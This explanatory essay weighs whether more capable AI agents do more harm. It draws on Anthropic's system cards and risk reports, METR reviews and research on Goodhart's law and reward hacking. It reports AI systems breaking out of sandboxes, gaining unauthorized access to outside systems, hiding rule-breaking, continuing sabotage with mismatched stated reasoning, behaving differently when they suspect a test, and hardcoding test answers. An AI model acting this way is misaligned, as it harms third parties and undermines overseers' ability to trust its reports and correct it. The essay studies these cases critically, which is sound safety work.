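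The number of actions can easily grow that much. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system by directing more than 1,000 helper agents around the clock for eight days. If they all worked throughout, they worked about 192,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work for one person. A mistake that happens once in 100,000 hours would have happened about twice.

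But an agent that does more tasks also does more good, so total harm can rise while the world becomes better off. In these invented figures, each successful task is worth 1 unit:

| Agent | Tasks | Errors | Harm per error | Total harm | Total good | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 900 | +800 |
| New, same harm per error | 5,000 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 4,950 | +4,900 |
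| New, five times the harm per error | 5,000 | 50 | 5 | 250 | 4,950 | +4,700 |
| New, a hundred times the harm per error | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4,950 | −50 |

Total harm passes its old level once each error does more than twice the damage, but net impact doesn't fall below its old level until each error does more than 83 times the damage. Even this comparison may understate the new agent's benefits, because tasks with higher stakes usually bring larger gains too. Evidence that total harm is rising is therefore not enough to support Worley's conclusion. The strongest case for it rests on harm per error, because one irreversible disaster could outweigh everything else in the table.

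### The careful mountain guide

The AI company Anthropic has reported something close to what Worley predicted. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model that April, calls it the best-aligned model Anthropic had released on essentially every measure. Yet Anthropic thought it probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any earlier model.

It explained this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide. She is more careful than a novice, but her clients may be in more danger because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote and dangerous places.

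Anthropic gave three reasons why the same might be true of its model. A more capable model can do more damage when it has a bad goal or misunderstands a request. It often solves problems in ways an ordinary user wouldn't think of, so people are less likely to notice an error in time. And because it usually does well, people give it more access and check it less often, which increases both the number of actions and the harm per error. Users could in principle decide against giving it more access and checking it less.

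The analogy leaves out what the clients get. They hire the guide to reach harder summits, and they may reasonably think the extra danger is worth it. But an AI agent's errors can also hurt people who never hired it, and those people have no such reason to accept the risk.

There is good evidence that Mythos Preview made fewer errors than earlier models. In one simulated test, a model had to finish a difficult job under time pressure, with nobody to ask and a destructive shortcut available. Mythos Preview did something destructive 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier model. It was ineffective another 0.5% of the time, for example because it gave up before looking for a safe alternative. A calculation of harm should include only the 0.3%, because giving up wastes time but doesn't destroy data.

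Anthropic also recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model, nearly all with earlier versions. A researcher asked one version to stop a single job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version published internal technical material that the user wanted to keep private. Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to finish their assigned tasks and had no hidden goal.

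Not all of these were honest mistakes. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, earlier versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it, and measurements of their internal activity suggested that they registered the deception. A rate just below that limit would produce nearly 1,000 cases in 100 million interactions. Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version. It admitted that it hadn't known how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff, partly because its automated tests were a poor imitation of long sessions on networked computers.

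Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models. This rating combines the chance that a model attempts something harmful with the chance that the attempt succeeds. It excludes honest mistakes by design, so it covers errors in values much better than the errors in understanding that Worley's well-meaning friend would make.

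### Did later models behave better?

In a later test, Anthropic placed several newer models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. It gave each model more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping, and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results, along with some scores for finding known software flaws. The coding scores come from Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. They are for Fable where a Fable version exists, because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model.

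| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Known flaws found | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 78.3% | 32.4% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | – | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 81.3% | 45.5% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 89.6% | 49.1% |

Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the rate fell by a factor of about 12.6. If errors in ordinary work fell in the same proportion, total harm from them would rise only if the number of actions multiplied by the harm per error grew more than 12.6-fold. For example, four times as many actions with four times the harm per error would raise total harm by about 27%. But most of these scenarios gave the model an incentive to break the rules, which most ordinary work doesn't, so the 3.1% is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

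The rates track capability only loosely. The most capable models on the list do behave best, as Shah would expect. But Opus 5.5, though clearly better at coding than Mythos 5.1, was only three percentage points better at finding flaws, and it left the sandbox less than a sixth as often. Mythos 5.2 found another 8% of the flaws, but its behavior hardly changed. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is about four scenarios out of 1,800, which could easily be chance. Mediasat adds that on Anthropic's other tests Mythos 5.2 was only about as good as Opus 5.5 at finding flaws, so these two models may not differ much in capability. The sudden drop from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5 looks more like the effect of different training than of greater intelligence.

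More capable models have also done worse on some tests. Before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, outside testers gave models the record of a task in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research, and let them continue it. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for the less capable Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its stated reasoning didn't match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The testers never saw Mythos Preview start such sabotage itself, so this is probably a narrow weakness, but it doesn't fit the idea that more capable models make fewer errors of every kind.

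### Do models behave the same way outside tests?

Among recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 most often expressed suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. If a model behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested, it would score better without being any safer.

Suspicion of being tested could alone explain the whole drop from 39% to 3.1% only if Mythos 5.2 recognized about 92% of the scenarios as tests. This assumes that it did nothing wrong in those scenarios and behaved exactly like Mythos 5 in the rest. If it recognized only half of the scenarios and did nothing wrong in those, its rate in the others would be 6.2%, still far below 39%.

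How often a model says it may be in a test is a poor guide to how often it recognizes one. When the outside testers asked Mythos Preview to tell records of real use from imitations, it was right 74% to 78% of the time. Without being asked, it raised the possibility of a test in only 12% of cases in one set of tests and 2.2% in another.

Training can create a similar problem even if the model never reasons about tests. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies have made their models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. This is concerning because, according to Christiano's recent lectures (published in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026), models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly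 instead of stopping. Anthropic has warned that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model did better on tests somebody built, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

These doubts mean that the measured error rate may be wrong by a large factor, though they don't show that the newer models are as bad as Mythos 5. The error rate is still the most precise of the three numbers in the accounting, because hardly anyone publishes how many consequential actions agents take or how much damage their errors do.

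### Accidents on real systems

A few errors have affected real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access to the real internet. According to Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху*, one model obtained administrator access, changed system settings and read a user's personal information.

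The measured rate of such accidents depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found the first three among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding a fourth elsewhere, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is less reassuring than it looks, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do this kind of harm. As people give agents wider access, more of the agents' work will resemble the first group.

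The incidents look at least partly like errors in understanding, because the models had a false belief about where they were. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that statement, according to a list of criticisms in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why they didn't notice, or why they didn't stop if they did.

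Christiano takes a darker view of another case, known as the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing ended up in control of the computers running their evaluation. He thinks it went almost the same way an attempt to take power from humans would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

People could still respond in these cases. Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four incidents and paused many of the tests that give models internet access. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some training to improve safety. The harm from an error stays limited as long as people can find the error and have time to act on it, but Anthropic didn't disclose the four incidents until months after at least one of them happened.

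### Low risk because of limited ability

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One of the main models assessed, Mythos 5, had the worst record in the sandbox test, so greater capability may not be the only reason for the higher rating. Mythos 5.2, released in November, had a rate one twelfth as high in that test, but the risk rating stayed at "low". The blogger Zvi tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi), though he thinks such ratings ultimately depend on "vibes".

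Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had meanwhile reviewed the August rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They didn't think Anthropic's evidence was strong enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

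This is the buffering claim applied to AI. METR considers the world fairly safe from these models for much the same reason that Worley considers it safe from his friends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the same idea, because its argument begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to hide what they do.

Safety that depends on a model's lack of skill doesn't last if models keep improving. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic in 1% of the situations where it could, and is so unskilled that only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The risk is one in 100,000 per situation. If a later model makes attempts just as often but succeeds half the time, the risk rises to one in 200. To return to the original risk, developers would have to make attempts 500 times rarer, or one in every 50,000 situations.

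They would then have to find out whether they had succeeded. If the true rate of attempts is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent scenarios is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. Seeing no attempts in 1,800 scenarios would therefore rule out only rates above about one in 600. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 scenarios without an attempt, all realistic enough that the model behaved as it would in real use. Monitoring models in real use can supply far more cases, but it would be less reliable if a model were skilled at hiding its actions.

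The buffer is probably already shrinking. METR found that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed, but this is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. METR's other results also suggest that the buffer is shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so it is harder to know how much of the buffer is left.

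While training Mythos 5.2, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI research. Anthropic says the model is about as good at those skills as Opus 5.5. The limits did not reduce its ordinary programming ability.

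## When does stronger optimization turn a small error in values into a large loss?

An agent can do harm without making any mistakes if it is very good at achieving something slightly different from what people want. The fourth step of Worley's argument depends on this harm growing faster than the good the agent does as it becomes more powerful, and Worley uses Goodhart's law to argue that it would.

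### Goodhart's law and Worley's use of it

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any *proxy*, a measure that someone pursues in place of what matters. IBM once paid programmers for each line of code, which rewarded long programs rather than good ones. French officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

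Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- *Regressional*: the proxy contains random error, so choosing the highest scores also selects the luckiest errors.
- *Extremal*: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in a storm stronger than its design allows for.
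- *Causal*: changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. A teacher who raises everyone's grades hasn't taught them anything.
- *Adversarial*: other people exploit the proxy for their own purposes, as the rat catchers did.

*Optimization pressure* is how hard and how widely an agent searches for outcomes that score well. Worley thinks that with enough of it, most proposals for aligning AI fail because of Goodhart's law. Nobody can observe human values directly, so the AI, or the people judging it, must select for something they can observe instead. He expects any difference between that measure and human values to grow until the system is no longer aligned. He doubts that gentler optimization would solve the problem, because it reduces the error without removing it.

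Shah complained that Worley had asserted this without arguing for it. Worley replied that he had argued for it in an earlier post, but that post relies mostly on examples. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an early account of the same idea, says that nobody had yet convincingly spelled out when the problem occurs. Researchers have since worked out some of the conditions under which it does.

### Choosing among uncertain options

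Suppose an agent scores many options and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores contain random errors, the chosen option's score is probably too high, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*.

In the simplest case, the true values and the errors are independent, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. If their standard deviations are *σV* and *σE*, an option that scores *u* has an expected true value of

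*u* · *σV*² / (*σV*² + *σE*²).

When the two standard deviations are equal, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 10 is worth 5. On average, the agent gets less than the score predicts, but searching harder still gets it something better. Several commenters on Worley's post made this objection.

The result can be worse if some estimates are much less reliable than others. In an example from Arbital, five options are each worth $10, with estimates that are typically off by $2. Another five each lose $20, with estimates that are typically off by $100. One of the bad options gets the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for an agent that picks at random. An agent that knew which estimates were unreliable could discount them.

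Rare but enormous errors can also make a wide search useless. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied *heavy-tailed* errors, which are extreme far more often than normally distributed ones. If errors are heavy-tailed enough, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error rather than a huge true value. As the agent demands higher scores, the expected true value of what it chooses falls back to the average of all the options. If the errors have thin tails and don't depend on the true value, the expected true value keeps growing.

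Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each option's score equals its true value, except for one option in 1,000, where a glitch adds an enormous amount that differs each time.

| Options searched | Chance of choosing a glitch | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
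| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

Searching 100 options is better than searching 10, but searching 10,000 is only as good as picking at random. Errors unrelated to true value can cancel the whole benefit of a search, but they don't make the agent choose options that are worse than average.

Kwa and colleagues tested two *reward models*, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use the scores from such models to train other models. The two models' scores looked mostly thin-tailed, which is encouraging. But the researchers warn that the errors in the scores probably depend on true value. For example, flattery may make an answer score too high while also making it less useful.

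### When a proxy leaves something out

An agent can do more damage if it has to take resources from something valuable to raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this in a model where people value several features of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The agent's proxy includes only some of the features.

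They proved that if the agent settles on the state with the highest proxy score, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the original state couldn't have had the highest one.

Their example is an algorithm that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but the algorithm counts only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and they start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. As the algorithm increases revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, the best possible. But if the algorithm keeps increasing those two, the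 total falls to about 14.1, with no variety or well-being left.

This doesn't yet show when the agent leaves people worse off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to answer that with a condition called *Compactness*. For any level of true value, the set of states that reach it with the available resources must include its boundary, and every feature must have upper and lower limits within that set. If this holds and some omitted feature can fall far enough, maximizing the proxy can push true value arbitrarily low.

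The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this is the wrong condition, and explains why with an example that has only two features. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, with true value *x* + *y*. Resources require that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with *x* and *y* at least 0.

The best state divides the resources equally, so 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10. This makes each feature about 3.32 and the total about 6.64. An agent that maximizes only *x* reduces *y* to 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so *x* and the total are both about 4.25. That is a loss of 1.75 if the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a gain of 0.25 if it started at (2, 2), worth 4.

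The agent could follow this path from (3, 3):

| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the agent uses spare resources and everyone gains. After that, more happiness (*x*) means less beauty (*y*), and each further unit of *x* takes away more *y* than the last. At (4, 2) the agent gives up *y* four times as fast as it gains *x*, and by the end 19 times as fast. An agent too weak to push *x* past 4 would have done no harm, but a slightly stronger one would gain another quarter of a unit of *x* and lose two units of *y*.

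Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee a loss. It holds in this example whatever the starting point, yet the world that starts at (2, 2) gains because beauty (*y*) has a lower limit. If that limit were −10, the agent would end with a total of about −5.7, and both worlds would lose.

Compactness is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by rescaling true value with an S-shaped curve so that it stays between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the states keep the same order, so the agent still makes the world that starts at (3, 3) worse.

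Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. If it holds, an agent that maximizes the proxy always misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If it holds, the agent eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. Both starting points satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance.

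Actual Balance is the kind of condition that Worley's fourth step needs. Neth finds it plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, so completely losing something important would outweigh other gains. But Shah could reasonably doubt that it holds for a well-meaning friend, who would not leave out anything so important. Neth's result covers where the agent ends up but not how soon it gets there, and it assumes that the agent can control every feature.

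### How wrong does the proxy have to be?

A proxy that ignores half of what matters has a large error. To allow for smaller errors, suppose instead that the agent in Neth's example maximizes *x* + *wy*, where *w* is the weight it gives to beauty and the correct weight is 1. At the maximum, 2ʸ must equal *w* times 2ˣ, as long as this doesn't make *y* negative.

| Weight on *y* | *x* | *y* | True value |
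|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.644 |
| 0.9 | 3.40 | 3.24 | 6.640 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Stronger optimization doesn't turn every small error in values into a large loss. Undervaluing beauty by 10% reduces the total by less than a tenth of a percent, even if the agent optimizes perfectly. Giving beauty only a quarter of the correct weight still leaves the world as good as it was at (3, 3).

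Leaving a feature out of the proxy can also cause little loss if the proxy includes enough others. With ten equally important features and resources of 100 instead of 20, the best total is about 33.2. An agent that ignores one of the ten still achieves about 31.1, a loss of only 6%. The loss is small because the features' values are added together, so more of one makes up for less of another. If the values were multiplied instead, losing one feature would reduce the total to zero, just as no amount of food helps someone who has no air. An important part of the dispute is therefore whether human values are more like a sum or a product, which these theorems do not settle.

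A small error can also cause a total loss if it rewards the agent for never finishing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple model in which a proxy slightly rewards a stage on the way to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages only about 0.1 per step. If the proxy also pays 5 for every step spent at the earlier stage, the agent scores highest by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

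### Can an agent separate the things people value?

Sam Marks, an AI researcher, accepts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem but doubts that an agent can vary each feature freely. Many things people value tend to occur together in states that are easy to reach, so it is hard to increase one without another, and harder still to increase one without ten others. Marks therefore expects that, at any given level of capability, a proxy with a small enough error will still work well.

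Neth's example also illustrates this. If an agent pursues only *x* but can't push it more than 1 unit above *y*, the total is 6.47, close to the best possible. If the agent can push *x* 2 units above *y*, the total falls to 6, and at 3 units it falls to about 5.3. The agent's aim is equally wrong in each case, but the loss grows as the agent becomes able to push *x* further above *y*.

Marks sees a race between greater capability, which shrinks the margin of error, and better methods of learning what people want, which make the proxies more accurate. He doesn't think it is obvious which will win. He suggests looking at existing markets for evidence. If companies that compete on profits and reviews make air conditioners that buyers wouldn't want if they understood them better, the margin may already be narrow. The answer also depends on whether people can still judge the work of AI systems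 that are much better than they are.

Alex Turner, who also works on AI alignment, thinks arguments like Worley's prove too much. Turner's brother surely cares about him imperfectly, yet Turner expects that the future would still hold plenty of value for him if his brother became a superintelligent dictator. Turner also thinks he could become much more intelligent without betraying his brother, because he would foresee which changes to himself would lead to betrayal and reject them. He also wouldn't search an enormous number of plans for the highest-scoring one, because he knows that such a search favors plans that only look good.

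This is a prediction about people who don't exist, and Worley would say that Turner's brother seems safe only because he is weak. Evolution also selected over a very long time for people who care for their relatives, and developers may not be able to give an AI similar motives. Turner now considers his presentation of the argument somewhat confused, but he is right that imperfect motives don't always lead to disaster. A brother or a friend probably values most of the same things as you do, in different proportions, and the table of weights shows that even large differences in proportion can be tolerable.

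Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent will usually cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. In one of their examples, an AI manages an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for avoiding outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its safety tests. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get even one software change accepted.

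Developers can fix any particular loophole once they know about it. Marklund and colleagues think there are too many to find, and they calculate how much information a safe goal would need. In the simplest version of their model, a share *q* of outcomes is safe, and the agent can reach any particular outcome with probability *a*. To make the agent's choice safe with probability *p*, the goal must contain at least

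(1/*a*) · [*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

bits of information about what people want. The number of bits grows as *a* shrinks, because the goal has to cover many outcomes that may turn out to be impossible. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each is reachable with a probability of one in a million, and the agent must be safe 90% of the time, this is about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. Developers could easily supply that much. If the probability is one in 10¹⁵, they would need about a petabyte, and Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to require even more.

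The theorem's weak point is its assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version groups similar outcomes that share a value, but one group's value still reveals nothing about another's. Human values have more of a pattern than this. Someone who knows that people dislike blackouts can work out that they would dislike most ways of causing one. The theorem shows that a long list of approved outcomes can't make a very capable agent safe, but it is much less informative about an agent that has learned the reasons behind people's preferences.

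Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, optimizing some crude proxy gently enough is better than leaving things as they are. The world that starts at (3, 3) gains in the same way until the agent pushes *x* past 4.

### Early experiments

The rise and fall in these models also appears when researchers train real systems. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimized language models to score well with them. The gold reward rose at first and later fell.

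When the language model wrote many answers and the smaller reward model picked the best, the gold reward followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, while *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. The gold reward would never have fallen if the errors had been normal and independent, as in the simplest case above, so at least one of those assumptions must have been false.

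Larger reward models and more data gave better results. More optimization did harm here, but a more capable agent, in this case a larger language model, didn't do more harm with the same amount of optimization. The gold reward of a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) peaked at almost the same distance as that of a model with 1.2 billion, and was overestimated by almost the same amount. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of formula fits training methods that don't use a separate reward model.

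In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxies for the true reward in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment and a video game. For five of the nine, true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of these cases it fell suddenly. In one simulation, an AI controlled some of the cars on a highway and was rewarded for a high average speed, although the real goal was short journeys. Small models let their cars merge from the ramp, but larger ones stopped them there forever, which kept the other cars moving fast.

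The type of error mattered, as in Neth's example. Four of the proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these caused true reward to fall. True reward also fell with three of the four proxies that measured something different from the real goal, and with the ninth, which measured traffic only near the ramp. The sample is small, but it suggests that ignoring something people value is more dangerous than valuing it too little.

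Sudden drops are a problem because people may have no warning before they make an agent more capable. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. This goes a little too far, since Gao and colleagues did predict how the gold reward would fall, though they could measure that reward directly. When people can't measure what they want, they may notice the decline only after the damage is done, too late for Neth's suggestion that they stop optimizing when things get worse.

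### Reward hacking as models improve

*Reward hacking* is when a system scores well on a proxy without doing what its developers wanted. Recent experiments mostly find that stronger models do this less, but still do it. If the proxy theorem described current models well, we would expect stronger models to do it more.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a small file reader to a complete operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as real users would. An agent building a database, for example, could see separate tests for joining and for grouping tables, while a hidden test required both at once. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task. The paper measures reward hacking as the difference between the visible and hidden scores.

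Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some. The gap grew by about 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More time to search for a solution didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form that computers can run. Instead, it wrote 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

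This measure combines cheating with lack of skill. An honest but mediocre programmer could also write features that work separately and fail together. So some of the improvement in stronger models probably comes from better programming rather than a greater willingness to do what the user wants. The user is better off either way, but people also give stronger models larger programs to write, so the gap in actual use could stay the same or grow even as models improve on each task.

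Training can teach models to cheat when they stop making real progress. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which trained small coding models by trial and error, two models began cheating at about the time their true performance stopped rising, and two others at about the time theirs dropped. The cheating carried over to harder problems but was less frequent, probably because those problems were also harder to cheat on.

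The quality of the reward seems to matter at least as much as the size of the model. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of several sizes on tasks involving both images and text. Larger models hacked less, but with a poor reward, even the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to get higher scores for worse results. With a better reward, it still hacked in 11.9% of cases. Larger models also made better use of the better reward.

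In Marks's race, the models that judge the work have to improve along with the models that do it. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The judges preferred the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time on average, but they did worse than chance on some types of trick. One judge chose the good answer only 21% of the time when the other answer had dropped its expressions of uncertainty. Size alone didn't help, since a judge with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of trick. An agent that can produce thousands of answers and submit the highest-scoring one will often find these weaknesses, even if it isn't looking for them.

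## Does greater intelligence improve an agent's values?

An agent pursuing a flawed proxy would do less harm if it became wise enough to notice the flaw and drop the proxy. If values improve with intelligence, an agent's aims get better as its power grows, so Shah's confidence in smarter agents could extend to harm from bad aims as well as from honest mistakes. Worley didn't expect values to improve with intelligence because of the orthogonality thesis.

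### What is possible and what is likely

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach an end. The same skill serves any end, just as a navigation app can find the fastest route to a hospital or a casino. A superintelligent agent could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

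Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Suppose a thousand laboratories each build a superintelligent agent. The orthogonality thesis is true if any of them could have ended up with an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand, but the net impact depends on how many actually do. In a footnote, Bostrom describes such combinations of intelligence and goals as logically possible, and warns that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard.

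*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from the claim that an intelligent agent could have terrible goals to the claim that it probably will, or even that we can infer nothing about its goals from its intelligence. In a small poll for the essay, 14 of 16 people thought the orthogonality thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility, so the confusion may have come partly from the question.

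Worley therefore needs the further premise that, in the agents people actually build, values will improve too little to make up for the extra power. The thesis doesn't help him with errors in understanding.

Intelligence and good values may go together for ordinary reasons. Almost everyone who builds AI wants it to be compatible with human life. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that if such AI is about as easy to build as any other kind, most intelligent AI will be compatible. This would result from the developers' efforts rather than from intelligence itself, but the world would still benefit. The essay's more speculative suggestion is that an agent might need some real sense of social responsibility to model social behavior well.

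### Could an agent reason its way to better goals?

Kant thought that a fully rational agent would also be moral. Hume thought that reasoning can't give an agent a new aim unless the agent already wants something that the aim would serve. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that this disagreement could have enormous practical consequences. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, AI systems might become more moral as they became more intelligent. People would also find it harder to set the values of later systems, because those systems might reject their predecessors' values as irrational. Chalmers leans toward Hume but isn't certain.

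Bostrom thinks his orthogonality thesis could be true even if Kant was right that a fully rational agent would act morally, because an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Bostrom thinks this man could be very intelligent even if his indifference is irrational.

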